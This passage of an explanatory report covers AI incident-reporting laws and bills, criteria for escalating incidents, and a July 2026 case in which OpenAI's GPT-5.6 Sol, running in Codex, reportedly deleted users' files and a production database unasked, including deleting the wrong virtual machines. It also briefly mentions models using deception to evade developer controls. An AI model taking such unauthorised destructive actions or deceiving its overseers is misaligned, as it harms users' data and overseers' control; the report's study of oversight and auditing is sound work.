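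McGregor points out that the EU and California rules cover only the most serious cases, and that nobody has yet built the systems to collect and analyse such data on a large scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would define terms such as "hazard" and "adverse event" and create a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary reports.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would see the evidence directly, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. The comparison doesn't mention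 public access to incident reports under any of the bills.

How a law defines an incident matters as much as who receives the report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. But the draft would leave out a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include.

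Outside auditors may arrive before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Public tracking will benefit only if those auditors accept reports from users and can check them against the logs. A duty to report can still leave the public without important details. Tesla, for example, withholds the software version from the public copies of its federal crash reports.

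### Which incidents the rules miss

Gomez and colleagues drew up eight reporting criteria, based partly on rules for finance and public health, and applied them to ten real incidents to test whether they identified the intended ones. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether similar incidents share a root cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether a near miss exposed a wider problem. Five incidents qualified for escalation to international coordination and two for a lower-level alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

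The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well on harm that builds up from many small cases. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and any one of them might seem too minor to escalate. EU rules for the financial sector require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent in the EU AI Act or SB 53.

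The researchers' handling of the images is hard to follow. An incident had to reach level 4 out of 5 to be escalated for severity. One passage puts the images at level 4 or 5 in aggregate, but another says the incident never rose above level 3 in any single category. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on judgement as well as the criteria. The researchers also chose the ten incidents themselves and did not include a large set of trivial ones, so the test can't show how many needless alarms the criteria would raise.

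Their criticism of existing thresholds is more convincing. SB 53 sets its catastrophic level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes a wide range of smaller harms. The EU law refers to "serious harm" to health without saying how a developer could measure it. Both laws also mostly apply only after harm has occurred, even though a developer may see its model help with a weapon and never learn what happened next.

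Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of continuing harms, as banks do with fraud losses. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show signs of risk such as psychosis or mania. A rise to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people. Only OpenAI could see such a rise, and it would first have to rule out that a change in the software that classifies the conversations had caused it.

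### From deleted files to a verified finding

In July 2026, programmers began posting that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind OpenAI's Codex agent, had deleted their files. *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) names three of them. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, lost almost everything on a Mac. Bruno Lemos lost a production database, and Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups.

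Three named people describing separate losses with the same new model were enough to justify an alarm. Сизов rightly cautions that a few users' claims don't prove statistically that the model was to blame. But two weeks before the release, OpenAI had warned in the system card, which describes the model's tests, that Sol tended to assume an action was allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden it, and could be careless with destructive actions.

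*危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) recounts an example from the card in which a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped their running processes and deleted working files. OpenAI had therefore already seen the same kind of mistake internally, which makes the users' reports more believable.

Observers also need to separate the events from their retellings. Shumer's post went viral, so many later posts may describe the same Mac. They also need to know which model each person was using. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a public bug report by lasertiger, gives the Codex version, reasoning setting and operating system. It lists the model as GPT-6 Sol, so it doesn't belong in a count of GPT-5.6's failures.

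Lemos's account is specific enough to test. According to 鹭羽, Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a small set of test data, and Sol created it, ran some tests, and then began deleting data without being asked. A tester could give the same job to Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, using disposable copies of a database. If Sol wiped the database in six of 100 runs and GPT-5.5 in none, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If neither wiped anything, Sol could still wipe data in up to 3% of such jobs.

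OpenAI confirmed the problem within days. *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reports that the company called the file deletions rare and described them as honest mistakes. *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (Ammon News, 2026) adds that they happened most often when users had given the system control of their computer without protections. The admission is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to deny it, but weak evidence of how often, because "rare" could mean one session in a thousand or one in a million.

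An auditor could verify Lemos's case with Lemos's permission and the time of the session:

1. Find the session in OpenAI's logs and check which model and settings were running at each step.
2. Identify the command that deleted the database, and whether the agent or a person issued it.
3. Compare that command with what Lemos had asked for and with the permissions in force.
4. Confirm the loss from Lemos's side. Lemos had made a backup an hour earlier, which would show what the database had contained.

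The auditor should give much less weight to the model's own account, such as Sol's message to Shumer that it had caused a serious data loss.

If the records matched, the auditor could report that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a user's database without authorisation. Customers could use that finding to demand a fix or compensation, depending on their contracts. Ranking Codex against Claude Code would also require knowing how many sessions each had run with full access.

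The finding would probably not trigger a report to California, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. In the EU, the loss of a company's database might count as serious harm to property, but the law doesn't define how large the loss must be. The July cases would probably meet Gomez and colleagues' criteria for an alert, because they appear to share a root cause and Lemos's backup turned a potential disaster into a near miss.
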